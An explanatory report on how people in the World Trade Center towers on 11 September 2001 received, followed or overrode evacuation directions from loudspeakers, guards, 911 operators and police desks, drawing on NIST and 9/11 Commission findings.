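# Human judgement and automated guidance in emergency evacuations, with the World Trade Center escapes of 11 September 2001 as the main case

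## How were the towers laid out, and how were people meant to be directed out?

An emergency evacuation is the movement of people out of a place that has become dangerous. People in a house usually see or smell a fire and walk out. Most people in a tall building cannot tell what has gone wrong or where, so they depend on directions from someone who should know more, such as an announcer on a loudspeaker, a colleague acting as warden or a telephone operator. People defer to a direction when they follow it in place of their own judgement, and override it when they act against it. Choosing between the two has become harder with the spread of automated guidance, which means directions that a machine selects or issues without a person deciding each one.

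The escape from the World Trade Center in New York on 11 September 2001 is unusually well documented. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the federal investigation of the buildings, gathered more than 1,000 new interviews with survivors, along with emergency calls, radio transcripts and building records. Some of the directions people received that morning were fatally wrong, but every spoken one came from a person rather than an automated system. Any lesson about automation is therefore an analogy, and it holds only as far as a rule a person reads aloud resembles a rule a computer carries out.

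### Two buildings and 102 minutes

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey began building the World Trade Center in 1966. The complex had seven buildings on 16 acres of lower Manhattan. World Trade Center 1, the North Tower, and World Trade Center 2, the South Tower, each had 110 storeys and stood about 1,350 feet (410 metres) high. Up to 50,000 people worked in the two towers on a given weekday, according to *Heroism and Horror*, the chapter on New York in the 9/11 Commission's report.

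Hijackers flew one airliner into the North Tower and, about 16 minutes later, another into the South Tower. The South Tower fell first. The head counts below come from *Federal Building and Fire Safety Investigation of the World Trade Center Disaster* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005), which bases them on a telephone survey of 803 survivors, the list of tower badge holders, and public records of the dead. The impact zone is the set of floors that each aircraft struck.

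| | North Tower | South Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hit | 8:46:30 | 9:02:59 |
| Tower fell | 10:28:22 | 9:58:59 |
| Time standing after the hit | 102 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Impact zone | about floors 93 to 99 | about floors 77 to 85 |
| People inside at 8:46 | 8,900 (± 750) | 8,540 (± 920) |
| Occupants who died | 1,462 to 1,533 | 630 to 701 |
| Of these, known to have been below the impact zone | 107 | 11 |

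The head counts have wide margins because the number of survivors is a projection from the survey. The death tolls for each tower are given as ranges because the investigators could not determine which tower 71 of the victims were in. New York City counted 2,749 dead at the site, including rescuers, bystanders and the people aboard the aircraft.

Whether people survived depended mostly on where they were when the aircraft struck. Over 99 percent of those below the impact zones got out. Nobody above the 91st floor of the North Tower did, because the crash had destroyed all three stairwells and the lifts there. Directions could make more difference in the South Tower, where everyone had about 16 minutes to decide whether to leave while the stairs and lifts still worked.

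Both towers were less than half full. Some firms started work later than 8:46, it was the first day of school for many children and the day of a primary election, and the observation deck in the South Tower had not yet opened.

### Three stairwells and 99 lifts

Each tower was a square about 207 feet on a side, with a central core that held the lifts, the ducts and three stairwells. Stairwells A and C were 44 inches (1.1 metres) wide and ran from the plaza level, one storey above the main lobby, to floor 110. Stairwell B was 56 inches (1.4 metres) wide and ran from six levels below ground to floor 107. Only B let people out at the main lobby, which connected to an underground shopping mall.

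The designers arrived at three stairwells per tower by calculating the exit width that the building code required. As an interstate agency, the Port Authority did not have to obey New York City's code, but it told its designers to follow the draft of a new version, which the city adopted in 1968. That code measured exit width in units of 22 inches and allowed 60 people per unit, twice as many as the 1938 code had. The designers expected 365 people on an office floor, who would need just over six units, rounded up to six and a half because the code counted in half units. Two stairwells of two units each and one of two and a half provided this width, enough for 390 people. Plans drawn under the old code had needed six stairwells for the same number. The calculation covered the people on one floor and did not consider how long 110 floors would take to empty through the same stairs.

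Where heavy lift machinery stood in the way, the stairs led into a transfer hallway, an enclosed corridor that ran sideways to where the steps continued. Stairwells A and C shifted like this at floors 42, 48, 66, 68, 76 and 82, and B at floor 76. Some shifts were only a few feet, but the longest ran over 100 feet, with several right-angle turns and smoke doors. Staff kept these doors closed to stop smoke from climbing the shaft, but left them unlocked. Someone going down for the first time could therefore come to a shut door at what looked like the end of the stairs.

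Between floors 76 and 82, stairwells A and C ran outside the core and farther apart. The second aircraft hit the South Tower at this height. Stairwell A was in the corner farthest from the damage and remained passable for a while.

Many stairwell doors were locked from the stair side, so people could not leave the stairs at every landing, though at least every fourth floor had a door that opened. Locked doors also blocked access to the roof. The 9/11 Commission found that the towers had no plan for rooftop evacuation, and that the roofs were a poor place to land a helicopter or gather a crowd because they were sloped, cluttered and exposed to radiation from broadcasting equipment.

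Each tower had 99 lifts serving the floors above ground, arranged in three stacked zones to save floor space. Local lifts from the lobby reached floors 9 to 40. To go higher, people took an express lift to a sky lobby on floor 44 or 78 and changed there to a local one. Someone who worked on floor 91, for example, changed on floor 78, which in the South Tower became the lower edge of the impact zone. Signs in every lift lobby told people to use the stairs in a fire unless otherwise instructed. The Port Authority's rules let the fire safety director or the fire department put lifts to use if they did not serve the burning floor.

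### Why most people were supposed to stay

The rule for a fire was phased evacuation. People on the fire floor and neighbouring floors were to walk down to at least three floors below the fire. Everyone else, which meant most of the tower, was to stay put and wait for rescue or further instructions.

Averill and colleagues ran computer models of people moving through an undamaged tower to see how much time the rule saved.

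| Simulated evacuation | People moving | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Phased, a few floors only | 600 | 4 to 11 |
| Whole tower, with about the number present on 11 September | 8,800 | 52 to 71 |
| Whole tower, full, without visitors | 19,800 | 92 to 112 |
| Whole tower, full, with visitors | 25,500 | 114 to 142 |

The ranges reflect different models and different assumptions about how long people take to set off. In one model, every extra thousand people added about five minutes. No one had validated any of the models for a building of 110 storeys, and the North Tower took about 100 minutes to clear, compared with 55 in the matching simulation. Scaling up from the real figure, the investigators estimated that a tower with 20,000 people would have needed more than three hours. The simulated times are too optimistic as forecasts, but moving a whole tower takes so much longer than moving 600 people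 that no plausible correction would close the gap.

There were other reasons for the rule. Fire chiefs told the 9/11 Commission that sending tens of thousands of people down the stairs can create many new problems, especially for people who are disabled or in poor health. Six percent of survivors reported a condition that slowed them, mostly a recent injury or a chronic illness, which comes to roughly 1,000 people across the two towers.

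Some floors were even laid out so that people could wait there during an evacuation. The restaurant on floors 106 and 107 of the North Tower could hold far more people than the stairs were sized for. In 1995 the Port Authority and the city's buildings department agreed to divide each floor into three fire-resistant areas where diners could wait for room on the stairs, which raised the number of people allowed on each floor to 1,170.

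The plan depends on sprinklers and fire-rated walls holding a fire to a floor or so until firefighters arrive, and on the stairs staying open. Averill and colleagues judged phased evacuation efficient for routine emergencies but wrong for an event on the scale of 11 September. The towers' emergency manual had fourteen chapters, on bomb threats, floods, gas leaks and structural damage among other things, but it did not specifically address an aircraft impact. The Port Authority also acknowledged to the Commission that it had no protocol for rescuing people trapped above a fire.

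The investigators then estimated what would have happened if both towers had been full that morning. They adjusted one model until it roughly reproduced the real flow of people out of the damaged buildings, then added occupants until each tower held 19,800. In the simulation, about 14,000 people could not get out before the collapses. Some 7,700 of them were trapped at or above the impact zones, where the model had no usable stairwell. The other 6,900 or so were below and had a way out but not enough time to use it. Very few people died that way in the real event, in good part because many desks were empty.

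### The rehearsal of 1993

The towers had been evacuated before, on 26 February 1993, when terrorists set off a 1,500-pound bomb in the garage beneath them. The blast killed six people and knocked out the power, the loudspeakers and the emergency lighting. Smoke rose through the lift shafts and stairwells, and within about a minute people on the 44th floor of the North Tower could see only a foot ahead. With no central guidance, many started down on their own. Clearing the floors took about four hours, and the last people stuck in lifts got out about eight hours after the blast.

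*Human Behavior in the World Trade Center Evacuation* (Fahy and Proulx, 1997), based on a survey of the towers' volunteer fire safety teams, reports that over 1,000 people were hurt while leaving after the 1993 bombing. Only 15 of the injured had wounds from the blast. This is the best evidence from the towers against moving everyone at once, but it is weaker than it looks, because most of the injuries came from smoke, and a crowd on clear, lit stairs would have fared better.

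Police helicopters lifted several small groups off the South Tower's roof in 1993. Some people who worked in the towers concluded that the roof was a recognised way out, though it never was.

The Port Authority spent an initial $100 million on improvements. Workers put luminous paint on the handrails and stair edges and gave the stairwell lights several sources of power, with batteries behind every other fixture. Each tower got a fire command station in its lobby. Floor wardens received flashlights, whistles and training, and disabled workers could ask for an evacuation chair, a device for carrying a person down stairs. Some survivors of 2001 told the Commission that these changes had greatly helped them. Eight years later, a new computerised alarm system was about 85 percent complete in the North Tower and 80 percent in the South. Contractors estimated that a quarter of the old system was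 still in use on the day of the attacks.

### Who was to tell people what to do

The Port Authority also created a dedicated post of fire safety director, supported by deputies, and kept one deputy on duty in each lobby at all times. A private leaseholder, Silverstein Properties, took control of the complex six weeks before the attacks, but the fire safety plan stayed essentially the same.

Under the plan, a smoke detector, a sprinkler or a person pulling a wall alarm sent a signal to the fire command station. According to NIST, New York City required such a station to have controls for the alarms on every floor, equipment for voice announcements and a two-way line to each floor's warden. The deputy fire safety director on duty alerted the director and the police. Meanwhile the warden, an employee appointed by the tenant company, gathered people in the corridor near the stairs with the help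 of deputy wardens and searchers, and reported by telephone to the lobby. The director consulted the wardens and decided which floors should move and by which stairwell, and the deputy director then normally made the announcement. A fire brigade drawn from the Port Authority police was to ride up in a freight lift to help anyone who could not manage the stairs. Once the city's fire department arrived, its chiefs took command.

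People who dialled 911, the emergency number, reached civilian operators employed by the police department, who passed calls about fires on to the fire department's dispatchers. Neither group had any link to the wardens or the loudspeakers.

Most of the directions in this arrangement were scripted guidance, which a person gives by following a rule or text fixed beforehand. The emergency manual contained the text for loudspeaker announcements. One announcement had a blank for the floor numbers, included the line "Please wait until we announce your floor number over the public address system", and ended with an apology for the inconvenience. Operators and dispatchers also had a standard procedure for high-rise fires, which was to tell callers to stay low, remain where they were and wait for rescuers.

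Improvised guidance is guidance that a person makes up on the spot, outside any written rule. The plan allowed the fire safety director to improvise by changing the prepared text to suit the emergency. Wardens also had to use their own judgement when they checked a stairwell for smoke and chose a route. Some of the most consequential directions on 11 September were improvised, including the loudspeaker advice to people in the South Tower to stay in their offices or go back to them.

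The towers had no automated guidance. Machines did much of the fire detection, and smoke detectors could automatically return lifts to the ground floor, but a person had to trigger any warning to occupants. Keough and Grill (2005), in the fire alarm volume of *Federal Building and Fire Safety Investigation of the World Trade Center Disaster*, found that even the alarm tone in the two towers sounded only when someone in the lobby switched it on. In the North Tower that happened 12 minutes after the impact. They noted that alarm systems are usually set to sound automatically, as was the one in 7 World Trade Center, a 47-storey office building across the street.

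People decided what the towers' occupants were told, though computers influenced who was addressed first. After the impact, the deputy in the North Tower's lobby followed protocol and directed his first announcements to the floors that had generated computerised alarms, telling people there to go down at least two floors below the smoke or fire and wait. Damage from the crash kept the announcements from reaching many parts of the building.

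## What did the loudspeaker announcements say, and why?

When the first aircraft hit the North Tower at 8:46, most people in the South Tower heard, saw or felt something, but few knew what it was. Some thought the trouble was in their own tower. Brian Clark, an executive at the brokerage firm Euro Brokers, saw flames swirling two yards outside his window on floor 84 and assumed that something had exploded upstairs. *Emergency Preparedness and Response*, a preliminary account by the 9/11 Commission's staff, includes his testimony. About 8,500 people now had to decide whether to stay or leave, and the deputy fire safety director in the lobby could speak to all of them at once over the loudspeakers.

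The written procedures contained no specific protocol for evacuating one tower after a major explosion in the other. At 8:49, the South Tower's deputy told the deputy on duty in the North Tower that he would not order people out until he had heard from "the boss from the Fire Department or somebody." The first fire chief reached the North Tower's lobby about three minutes later. The 9/11 Commission considered the South Tower deputy's decision to wait consistent with protocol.

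### "Building 2 is secure"

Before any evacuation order came, a voice on the South Tower's loudspeakers told people they were safe. Clark remembered strobe lights, a siren and a familiar voice saying, "Building 2 is secure. There is no need to evacuate Building 2." The speaker added that people on their way out could use the re-entry doors and the lifts to return to their offices, then repeated the message.

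Averill and colleagues compared the memories of many survivors and arrived at a shorter version, in which the speaker reported a fire in the North Tower, said the South Tower was secure and finished with "Please return to your offices." These survivors remembered being asked to return, whereas Clark remembered being told he could. Another survivor, from a floor in the teens, remembered being given a choice between staying put and going back up. Retellings have tended to make the wording stricter. American RadioWorks' *The Response on the Ground* says the Port Authority ordered people to stay where they were, although it quotes Clark's milder version a few lines later.

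Some listeners took the message as a suggestion that it was safe to go back, and others took it as an instruction. One survivor worked on a floor in the 30s, where managers had told staff to leave without waiting for the building's management. The survivor was already on the stairs when the announcement came, and remembered the words as "You may return to your office." They took a lift back up "as instructed" and were on the phone home, saying that everything was fine, when the second aircraft hit.

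### 8:49 or 9:00?

The two official investigations give different times for the announcement. The 9/11 Commission places it at about 8:49, around the time of the conversation between the two deputies. Averill and colleagues place it at 9:00, three minutes before the second impact.

The difference matters because half of the South Tower's survivors had left their floors within about five minutes of noticing that something was wrong. An announcement at 8:49 would have reached many of them while they were still deciding, and would have discouraged leaving for most of the time available. By 9:00 most had set off, so an announcement then could mainly have turned people back or encouraged those still on their floors to stay. These figures cover only survivors, and those who died may well have been slower to leave.

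Clark's testimony gives some support to the earlier time. When the second aircraft hit, he was talking to a man who had gone down between six and ten floors and come back up because of the announcement. If the later time is right, the man had only about three minutes to do this, which is possible but would probably have required a lift. The survey supports the later time. Fifty-four percent of the South Tower's survivors said they had received information over the loudspeakers, and about 40 percent had left the building before the second aircraft hit. If the announcement had been made at 8:49, when nearly everyone was still inside, more than 54 percent would probably have heard it. The later time therefore seems somewhat more likely, but both times depend on the memories of people who had little reason to check a clock. The deputy may also have made the announcement more than once, although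 neither group of investigators reports that he did.

### What the protocol covered and what the speaker added

The speaker told people that the incident was in the other tower, which the 9/11 Commission found consistent with protocol. He also advised them to stay in their offices or go back to them. That advice matched no written protocol, and the Commission knew of no instruction to the deputy that day that would explain it. The first part of the message was therefore scripted, and the second part, which did the harm, was improvised. Nobody can ask the speaker why he added it, because the deputy believed to have made the announcement died when the South Tower fell, as did the fire safety director for the whole complex.

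The plan allowed the speaker to depart from the prepared text, but the problem was what the speaker added. The Commission thought a purely advisory announcement would not have dissuaded people who had decided on their own to leave. If the speaker had stopped after reporting where the fire was, people on the stairs would have had less reason to turn round.

The script was at fault as well as the improvisation. It called for waiting for the fire department, and the wait used up most of the 16 minutes. A deputy who followed procedure exactly would not have told anyone to leave, though he would not have discouraged anyone from leaving.

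The second announcement, at 9:02, was also improvised, but unlike the first it allowed for evacuation. Its wording is much more certain because a home answering machine recorded it in the background of a message from someone on floor 98. The speaker repeated that the situation was in Building 1, but added that, depending on how things were on their own floor, people "may wish to start an orderly evacuation". The second aircraft hit less than a minute later.

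Even with more time, this message might not have persuaded many people to leave. It made leaving depend on conditions on the listener's own floor, and the South Tower was still undamaged. Averill and colleagues found only one person in the published survivor accounts who mentioned it, and could not explain why so many more people remembered the first announcement.

### Sent back from the lobby

Some people received the same advice face to face. Security officials in the main lobby told a group of about 20 who had come down by lift to go back upstairs. Officials gave similar advice in the upper sky lobby on floor 78, where many people were waiting for express lifts to the ground. According to the 9/11 Commission, none of these officials was on the fire safety staff.

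Stanley Praimnath, an assistant vice president at a bank, told the 9/11 Commission's staff that he had reached the lobby turnstiles when a guard asked where he was going. Praimnath said he was going home because he had seen fireballs. The guard told him that his building was "safe and secure" and that he should return to his office. Praimnath went back up to floor 81, where he looked out and saw an airliner coming straight at him. He dived under his desk as a wing cut through the office. Clark, who was in the stairwell, heard him shouting and pulled him out of the wreckage, and both survived.

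In a focus group with Averill and colleagues, another survivor described a guard in the lobby sending a full lift back up. The investigators presumed the guard wanted to keep South Tower workers out of the way of people leaving the North Tower. Security staff also led some people off the stairs at the sky lobbies a few minutes before the first announcement. After hearing it, they stood about with colleagues trying to decide what to do. Hundreds of people were in the sky lobby on floor 78, at the lower edge of the impact zone, when the second aircraft hit. Many died or were severely injured.

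### Better advice that went elsewhere

While the loudspeakers were telling people that the South Tower was secure, several officials had already concluded that everyone should leave it. By 8:57 the fire chiefs in the North Tower's lobby had asked building staff and a Port Authority police officer to evacuate the South Tower. They judged that the damage to the North Tower made the whole complex unsafe, and were not thinking of a second aircraft. *First Chief on the Scene*, the first-arriving chief's own account in Fire Engineering, describes him and his colleagues giving this instruction to the fire safety director in person. It is not known whether the instruction reached the director's deputy in the South Tower.

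At 8:58 an unidentified speaker on another emergency channel said they wanted to start evacuating both towers. At 9:00 the Port Authority police commander for the site ordered civilians out of the entire complex, using a police radio channel that the deputy in the South Tower could not hear. The 9/11 Commission's staff attributed the order to the danger from jet fuel.

Some people in the South Tower got the better advice by calling the Port Authority police desk in 5 World Trade Center, a smaller building in the complex. At 8:49 a caller from the bank Morgan Stanley asked about the situation, and the officer said everybody should get out right away. When the caller asked whether anyone had announced an evacuation of the South Tower, the officer answered, "We are trying to do that right now." Four minutes later a caller on floor 95 asked whether to evacuate all their people, and the officer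 replied, "Yes. Yes. Yes. Everybody."

However, two callers to the same police desk received opposite answers within a minute or so of each other. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of 9/11 Calls Show Fear, Confusion* (2003) includes one of these calls, made from floor 92 of the South Tower about 15 minutes before the second impact. The caller knew there had been an explosion and asked whether to stay or go, and an officer replied, "I would wait till further notice." In a fuller extract in Younge's *9 11 last calls reveal horror*, the officer first asked whether there was smoke on the floor, and the caller said there was none.

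| Time | Who gave the direction | Direction for the South Tower | Who could hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8:48 | Police desk officer | Wait for further notice | One caller, on floor 92 |
| 8:49 | Police desk officer | Everybody leave | One caller, from Morgan Stanley |
| 8:49 or 9:00 | Speaker on the loudspeakers | Stay or go back, the building is secure | Most people still inside |
| 8:53 | Police desk officer | Everybody leave | One caller, on floor 95 |
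| By 8:57 | Fire chiefs in the North Tower | Evacuate | Building staff and a police officer beside them |
| 9:00 | Port Authority police commander | Evacuate the whole complex | Officers on one radio channel |
| 9:02 | Speaker on the loudspeakers | Leave if conditions on your floor warrant it | People still inside, though few recalled it |

The loudspeakers could reach far more people than any telephone or police radio, but the deputy using them in the South Tower had the least information. The chiefs had walked through a lobby with blown-out windows and badly burned people in it. The deputy was in an undamaged building, and nobody is known to have told him what the chiefs had decided.

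### A firm that did not wait

Morgan Stanley occupied more than 20 floors of the South Tower, and its own security officials decided to evacuate the staff, which they could do without the deputy's permission. The police desk's answer at 8:49 may have encouraged them, but the transcript does not show whether the caller passed it on or whether the evacuation had already begun.

Other people inside the tower made similar decisions on a smaller scale. Some fire wardens advised people to leave. A manager on a floor in the 90s, where staff could see the fire across the gap, told everyone without special responsibilities to go. Their decisions were simpler than the deputy's because they had to consider only their own people, not crowding on the stairs or in the streets. They were also closer to the smoke, flames and debris, which anyone at a north or west window could see.

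### The case for staying

The Port Authority suggested to the 9/11 Commission's staff that debris and people falling outside the building may have prompted the advice to stay put. The danger was real, and a falling person reportedly killed the first firefighter to die that day. But people could leave without crossing the open plaza. According to Averill and colleagues, police and building officials had arranged within about ten minutes of the first impact to send people from both towers through the underground shopping mall. The debris was therefore a better reason to control how people left than to send them back up 80 floors.

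Building officials also regarded moving thousands of people down the stairs as inherently dangerous, and the injuries of 1993 seemed to confirm this. A crowd leaving the South Tower could have held up people escaping from the North Tower and firefighters on their way in.

Above all, nobody giving advice seems to have imagined a second aircraft. One of the first fire chiefs to arrive called the idea "beyond our consciousness." As far as the deputy knew, the South Tower was an undamaged building next to a burning one, and staying inside is sensible during most fires in a neighbouring building.

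The 9/11 Commission wrote that no decision had drawn more criticism than the failure to evacuate the South Tower at once. It concluded that a firm and prompt order would probably have led many people to safety, but found the advice to stay understandable in its context. It found it less understandable that guards told people in the lobby to return to their offices, when they could have kept them there or perhaps sent them out through the underground mall. It also noted that the fire department and the police had ordered the tower's evacuation within 12 minutes of the first impact, and presumed that this would have gone ahead if the second aircraft had not hit.

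This verdict is fair to the deputy, though perhaps generous to the system around him. The fire chiefs had not foreseen a second aircraft either, but by 8:57 they had decided that the South Tower should be evacuated. They needed only to believe that a disaster of that size made the neighbouring building unsafe. The deputy lacked their view of the damage and any way of hearing from people who had it. An order at 8:57 would have left about six minutes before the second aircraft hit, which is not long for someone on floor 95, but the lifts were still running.

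### After the second impact

The 9/11 Commission thought the South Tower's loudspeakers had probably stopped working once the aircraft hit, although people on floor 97 told emergency operators they had heard announcements to go down the stairs. Averill and colleagues later found an announcement in the background of several emergency calls. It began at 9:20 and lasted about a minute. The announcer said conditions in the lobby seemed "to have subsided somewhat" and told people they could leave through the underground mall if they wished. The wording was again improvised and very different from the prepared evacuation text. None of the survivors whose accounts the investigators collected remembered it, perhaps because about three-quarters of the South Tower's survivors had left by then. Two people trapped above the impact zone heard it and responded to it in their calls.

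### The North Tower: announcements that few people heard

The deputy fire safety director in the North Tower, by contrast, was willing to order an evacuation but could not make himself heard. As wardens began telephoning, he announced to the affected floors, in general terms, that staff were investigating an alarm and that people should stand by. As reports came in from more floors, he wrote the floor numbers on a pad and waited for a supervisor. For about ten minutes he did not know that an airliner had hit the building.

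He then told the whole tower to leave. At first he read the evacuation script, but later he dropped it and told people to take the stairs and keep out of the lifts, because the lifts were crashing. The timing of this order is also disputed. A fire safety director who had come to the lobby told the first fire chiefs that the order had gone out within one minute of the impact, and the 9/11 Commission's staff at first accepted this. The Commission's final report left the question open, because the deputy himself said he gave the order within about ten minutes. The deputy's account fits better with the floor-by-floor messages, which would have made little sense after an order to everyone.

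The exact minute probably made little difference to the people upstairs. The crash had sent burning fuel down the lift shafts and wrecked communications equipment on floor 22, which probably cut off building-wide announcements. The deputy did not know about the damage and kept making announcements. In the telephone survey by Averill and colleagues, 14 percent of the North Tower survivors reported getting some information from the loudspeakers, so the Commission staff's conclusion that apparently no one had heard the order was too strong. But only two survivors remembered hearing building-wide announcements, both around the time the South Tower fell, and neither could recall the details.

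The damage kept both good and bad directions from reaching people. Anyone who obeyed the early messages would have stood by, or walked down a couple of floors and waited, in a tower that was going to collapse. Most people below the impact zone who could get out did so without waiting for an announcement. When Averill and colleagues asked the North Tower's survivors to give one reason why they left, 20 percent named the building's movement, 20 percent named fear or a sense of danger, and 14 percent said that someone had told them to go. But the silence delayed a few people who had learned in drills to wait for instructions. One survivor on a floor in the 70s, who had been through the 1993 bombing, stayed near their desk hoping to hear something over the speakers or the alarm. A secretary on a floor in the 60s asked colleagues whether they weren't supposed to wait for an announcement.

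At 9:20, more than half an hour after the impact, people on floor 39 of the North Tower called the Port Authority police desk. "We're not getting any messages," one of them said. The officer told them to come down by the stairs.

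## What did emergency telephone operators tell callers?

Nearly all 911 operators told callers in the towers to "sit tight", according to *Voices of 9/11* (Lefkowitz, 2006). This was their standard advice for high-rise fires, whereas the police desk told the callers on floor 39 to leave.

New York City fought the release of the 911 recordings. In March 2005 the New York State Court of Appeals ordered it to release the operators' words but allowed it to cut out the callers'. The recordings came out in 2006 with only the operators' side, so listeners can hear the advice but often have to guess the question. The Los Angeles Times' *Half the Conversation Conveys Horror of 9/11* (2006) counted 130 calls from inside the towers, some on behalf of as many as 100 people. The city could identify only 28 of the callers, and one of those survived. The low survival rate among identified callers is weak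 evidence against the advice, since many people called 911 precisely because they could not get out.

### Why the rule was to stay

David Rosenzweig, president of the fire dispatchers' union, defended the advice after the recordings came out. He told the Los Angeles Times that people above a fire have no way out, because the exits "are like chimneys." China Daily (2006) also reported his remark that the same instructions save lives every day.

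The 9/11 Commission's staff described the advice as a lesson of the 1993 bombing but, as Rosenzweig remembered it, dispatchers had already used the same protocol in 1993.

This advice makes sense if firefighters can reach the caller before the smoke does. They had no chance of reaching most of the people waiting in the North Tower in time. The lifts were out, and firefighters had to climb with about 100 pounds of clothing and equipment. Shortly before 10:00, more than an hour after the impact, the highest fire company had reached floor 54. Around 9:50, a dispatcher was still promising a man on floor 105 of one of the towers that someone would come up to him.

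### What the operators did not know

Nobody told the 911 operators or the fire department's dispatchers that the fire chiefs had decided to empty both towers. Other people also had facts that would have changed the advice callers received.

| Fact | Who knew it | What happened on the telephones |
|---|---|---|
| The chiefs wanted both towers empty | Fire chiefs, by 8:57 | Most operators kept telling people to stay |
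| Helicopters could not land on the North Tower's roof | A police pilot, at 8:58 | Operators could not warn callers who spoke of climbing there |
| The South Tower's impact zone began at about floor 78 | A fire company in that tower | Operators could not say whether the fire was above or below a caller |
| Stairwell A in the South Tower was passable, at least at first | People who had walked down it | No operator could direct callers to it |
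| The South Tower had fallen | A police pilot and a fire boat's crew, at 9:59 | At 10:15 a dispatcher asked, "It's still standing, right?" |

The dispatchers worked in four offices around the city, including one in Central Park, several miles from the towers. Little information reached them, and some of it was wrong. One told a caller that he had no radio or television and knew only what callers told him. Another advised someone to listen to the news on the radio. At 9:17 they heard that the fires had subsided, which may have been a garbled version of the announcement in the South Tower, at about 9:20, that conditions in the lobby had subsided somewhat.

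Relatives and co-workers at home were often better informed than the emergency operators. Averill and colleagues interviewed a survivor from a floor in the 80s of the North Tower who began to leave after a co-worker rang from home to say that a plane had hit the building and "you better get out of there". Another survivor, on a floor in the 40s of the South Tower, saw the first crash reported on CNN and headed for stairwell A.

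Even commanders on the scene were short of information. *The Emergency Response Operations* (Lawson and Vettori, 2005) reports that a senior officer in the North Tower said he would have known more watching television at home. The fire department used a communications van to link its command post with the dispatchers. The usual van could also receive the police channel that the helicopter pilots used, but on 11 September it was being repaired, and the backup van could not receive that channel.

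Callers' reports were slow to reach commanders, and some changed on the way. At about 9:37 a caller on floor 106 of the South Tower reported that a floor somewhere in the 90s was collapsing. The operator passed this on inaccurately, and about 15 minutes later a police dispatcher told officers that floor 106 was crumbling. A report that 100 people were trapped on floor 105 of the North Tower reached the communications van but not the chiefs in that tower's lobby.

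### Floors 83 and 73

A group on floor 83 of the North Tower repeatedly asked 911 operators whether the fire was above or below them. They also asked for any information from outside or from the news. Staff transferred them back and forth several times and told them to stay put. The aircraft had hit about ten floors above them, and the 9/11 Commission received a report that at least one stairwell was "clear and bright" from the upper 80s down. The group probably died. Debris had jammed some doors on those floors, so they might not have been able to reach the stairs whatever anyone told them.

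Callers' locations may have reached the commanders. *Fire Dispatch Operator Manhattan* (2001), History on the Net's transcript of the dispatchers' radio traffic, records a dispatcher reading the communications van a list of twelve places to check in the North Tower. The last is a room on floor 83. The time was 9:35, some 49 minutes after the impact.

In the South Tower, an operator told a caller on floor 73 to stay there, although the caller protested that oxygen was running out. Floor 73 was four floors below the impact zone. Stairwells A and B were well lit from the lower 70s down, and conditions in them were generally normal. The last known 911 call from the floor came at 9:52, seven minutes before the tower fell.

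### The man on hold

Brian Clark, who had pulled Stanley Praimnath out of the wreckage on floor 81, stopped on floor 31 to call 911. He had passed an injured person on floor 44 who needed a medic and a stretcher. The operator took the details, said he had to speak to a supervisor and put him on hold. After a long wait he told the story to someone else, who put him on hold again. He told the third person that he would say it only once, gave the details and hung up. The call lasted more than three minutes.

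The procedure for sorting calls caused the delay, because fire and ambulance dispatchers questioned callers again after 911 operators transferred them. The system was also overloaded. New York's 911 operators handle about 33,000 calls on an average day but logged more than 50,000 on 11 September, according to testimony by Rudolph Giuliani, then the mayor, cited in City Limits.

Clark also knew a way down through the impact zone, because he had just taken stairwell A from floor 84. This was more valuable than the injured person's location, since at least a hundred people were still alive on floors 88 and 89 after the impact, and some of them called 911 for directions. In Clark's account of the call, nobody asked how he had got down. The operators' job was to find out where help should go, so they had no reason to ask.

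### Floor 64

The clearest case of conflicting advice involved a group of Port Authority employees on floor 64 of the North Tower, about 30 floors below the fire. They were not trapped but, unlike most people on the upper floors, had chosen not to leave straight after the impact.

At 8:59 someone outside the World Trade Center, who had been in telephone contact with the group, called the Port Authority police desk at Newark Airport. An officer there said the group should evacuate. At 9:10 the employees themselves called a different Port Authority police desk, in Jersey City, which told them to "be careful, stay near the stairwells, and wait for the police to come up". At 9:31 the outside contact called Newark again, and the desk said the group should "absolutely" evacuate. The contact replied that the fire department had told the group the opposite, advice that the 9/11 Commission concluded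 could only have come through 911.

Newark gave the right answer twice, both times to someone who was not in the building. Jersey City, and apparently 911, told the people on floor 64 directly to wait. They eventually started down the stairs, but most of them died when the tower fell at 10:28.

The group probably had enough time to escape at 9:10, and perhaps at 9:31. People from floor 91, 27 floors above them, had walked down and left the complex by 9:59. The telephone advice was not the only cause of the group's delay, because they had already stayed for some minutes before any of the recorded calls. But they kept asking for advice, and a consistent answer might well have persuaded them to leave.

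### Operators who left the script

Several 911 operators learned from earlier callers how bad conditions were and, on their own initiative, advised later callers to evacuate if they could. The Los Angeles Times found only a handful of such cases in the recordings. Other operators did not directly tell callers to leave. "If you feel your life is in danger, do what you must do," one said at about 9:00, adding that he or she could give no more advice.

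Not all the improvised advice was good. One dispatcher first told a group of about 60 people on floor 105 to lie on the floor and put wet towels over their heads. When the caller indicated that the fire was coming from below, the dispatcher told them to find another staircase and try to get upstairs. The doors to the roof were locked, and the police had already ruled out landing helicopters there.

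The advice on windows was the least consistent. Most operators warned callers not to break them, because air could feed the fire and black smoke could blow in from outside, but some said that callers could. The Los Angeles Times' *Anguish of 9/11 Returns in Newly Released Tapes* quotes an operator telling a woman to break a window "if you have to" and otherwise to leave it alone. A dispatcher quoted by FireRescue1 told a caller on floor 106 not to leave and to open the windows if possible, though the towers' windows did not open. When a caller on floor 86 of the North Tower needed air, the operator agreed but would not recommend breaking the glass, and then had nothing more to say.

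Some operators stayed on the line when they had no more advice to give. Melissa Doi, a 32-year-old financial manager, called from floor 83 of the South Tower, inside the impact zone, and asked the operator not to hang up. The operator stayed on the line for 24 minutes and kept talking long after Doi went silent, according to HeraldNet's *Tapes released of frantic calls on Sept. 11* (2006).

### Better advice from the police desk

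The Port Authority police desk in 5 World Trade Center generally told callers from the North Tower to leave if they could. Its officers were next to the towers and on the radio channel that their commander used at 9:00 to order everyone out. Even so, the desk gave South Tower callers contradictory answers before the second impact. Firehouse's *9/11 Transcripts Reveal Haunting Images* reports that an officer told a caller on floor 92 to wait, and that a similar caller soon afterward got the same reply.

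The desk could do little for people above the fire. The assistant manager of the restaurant at the top of the North Tower asked where she should send her guests and staff. The Independent quotes the officer telling her to call back in two or three minutes while he tried to find out which way they should go down, but there was no way down. The officers also had to answer calls from the media, including a West Coast radio talk show and a European news service. Lawson and Vettori thought these calls might have delayed urgent messages to rescuers.

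### The rule, the facts and the missing channel

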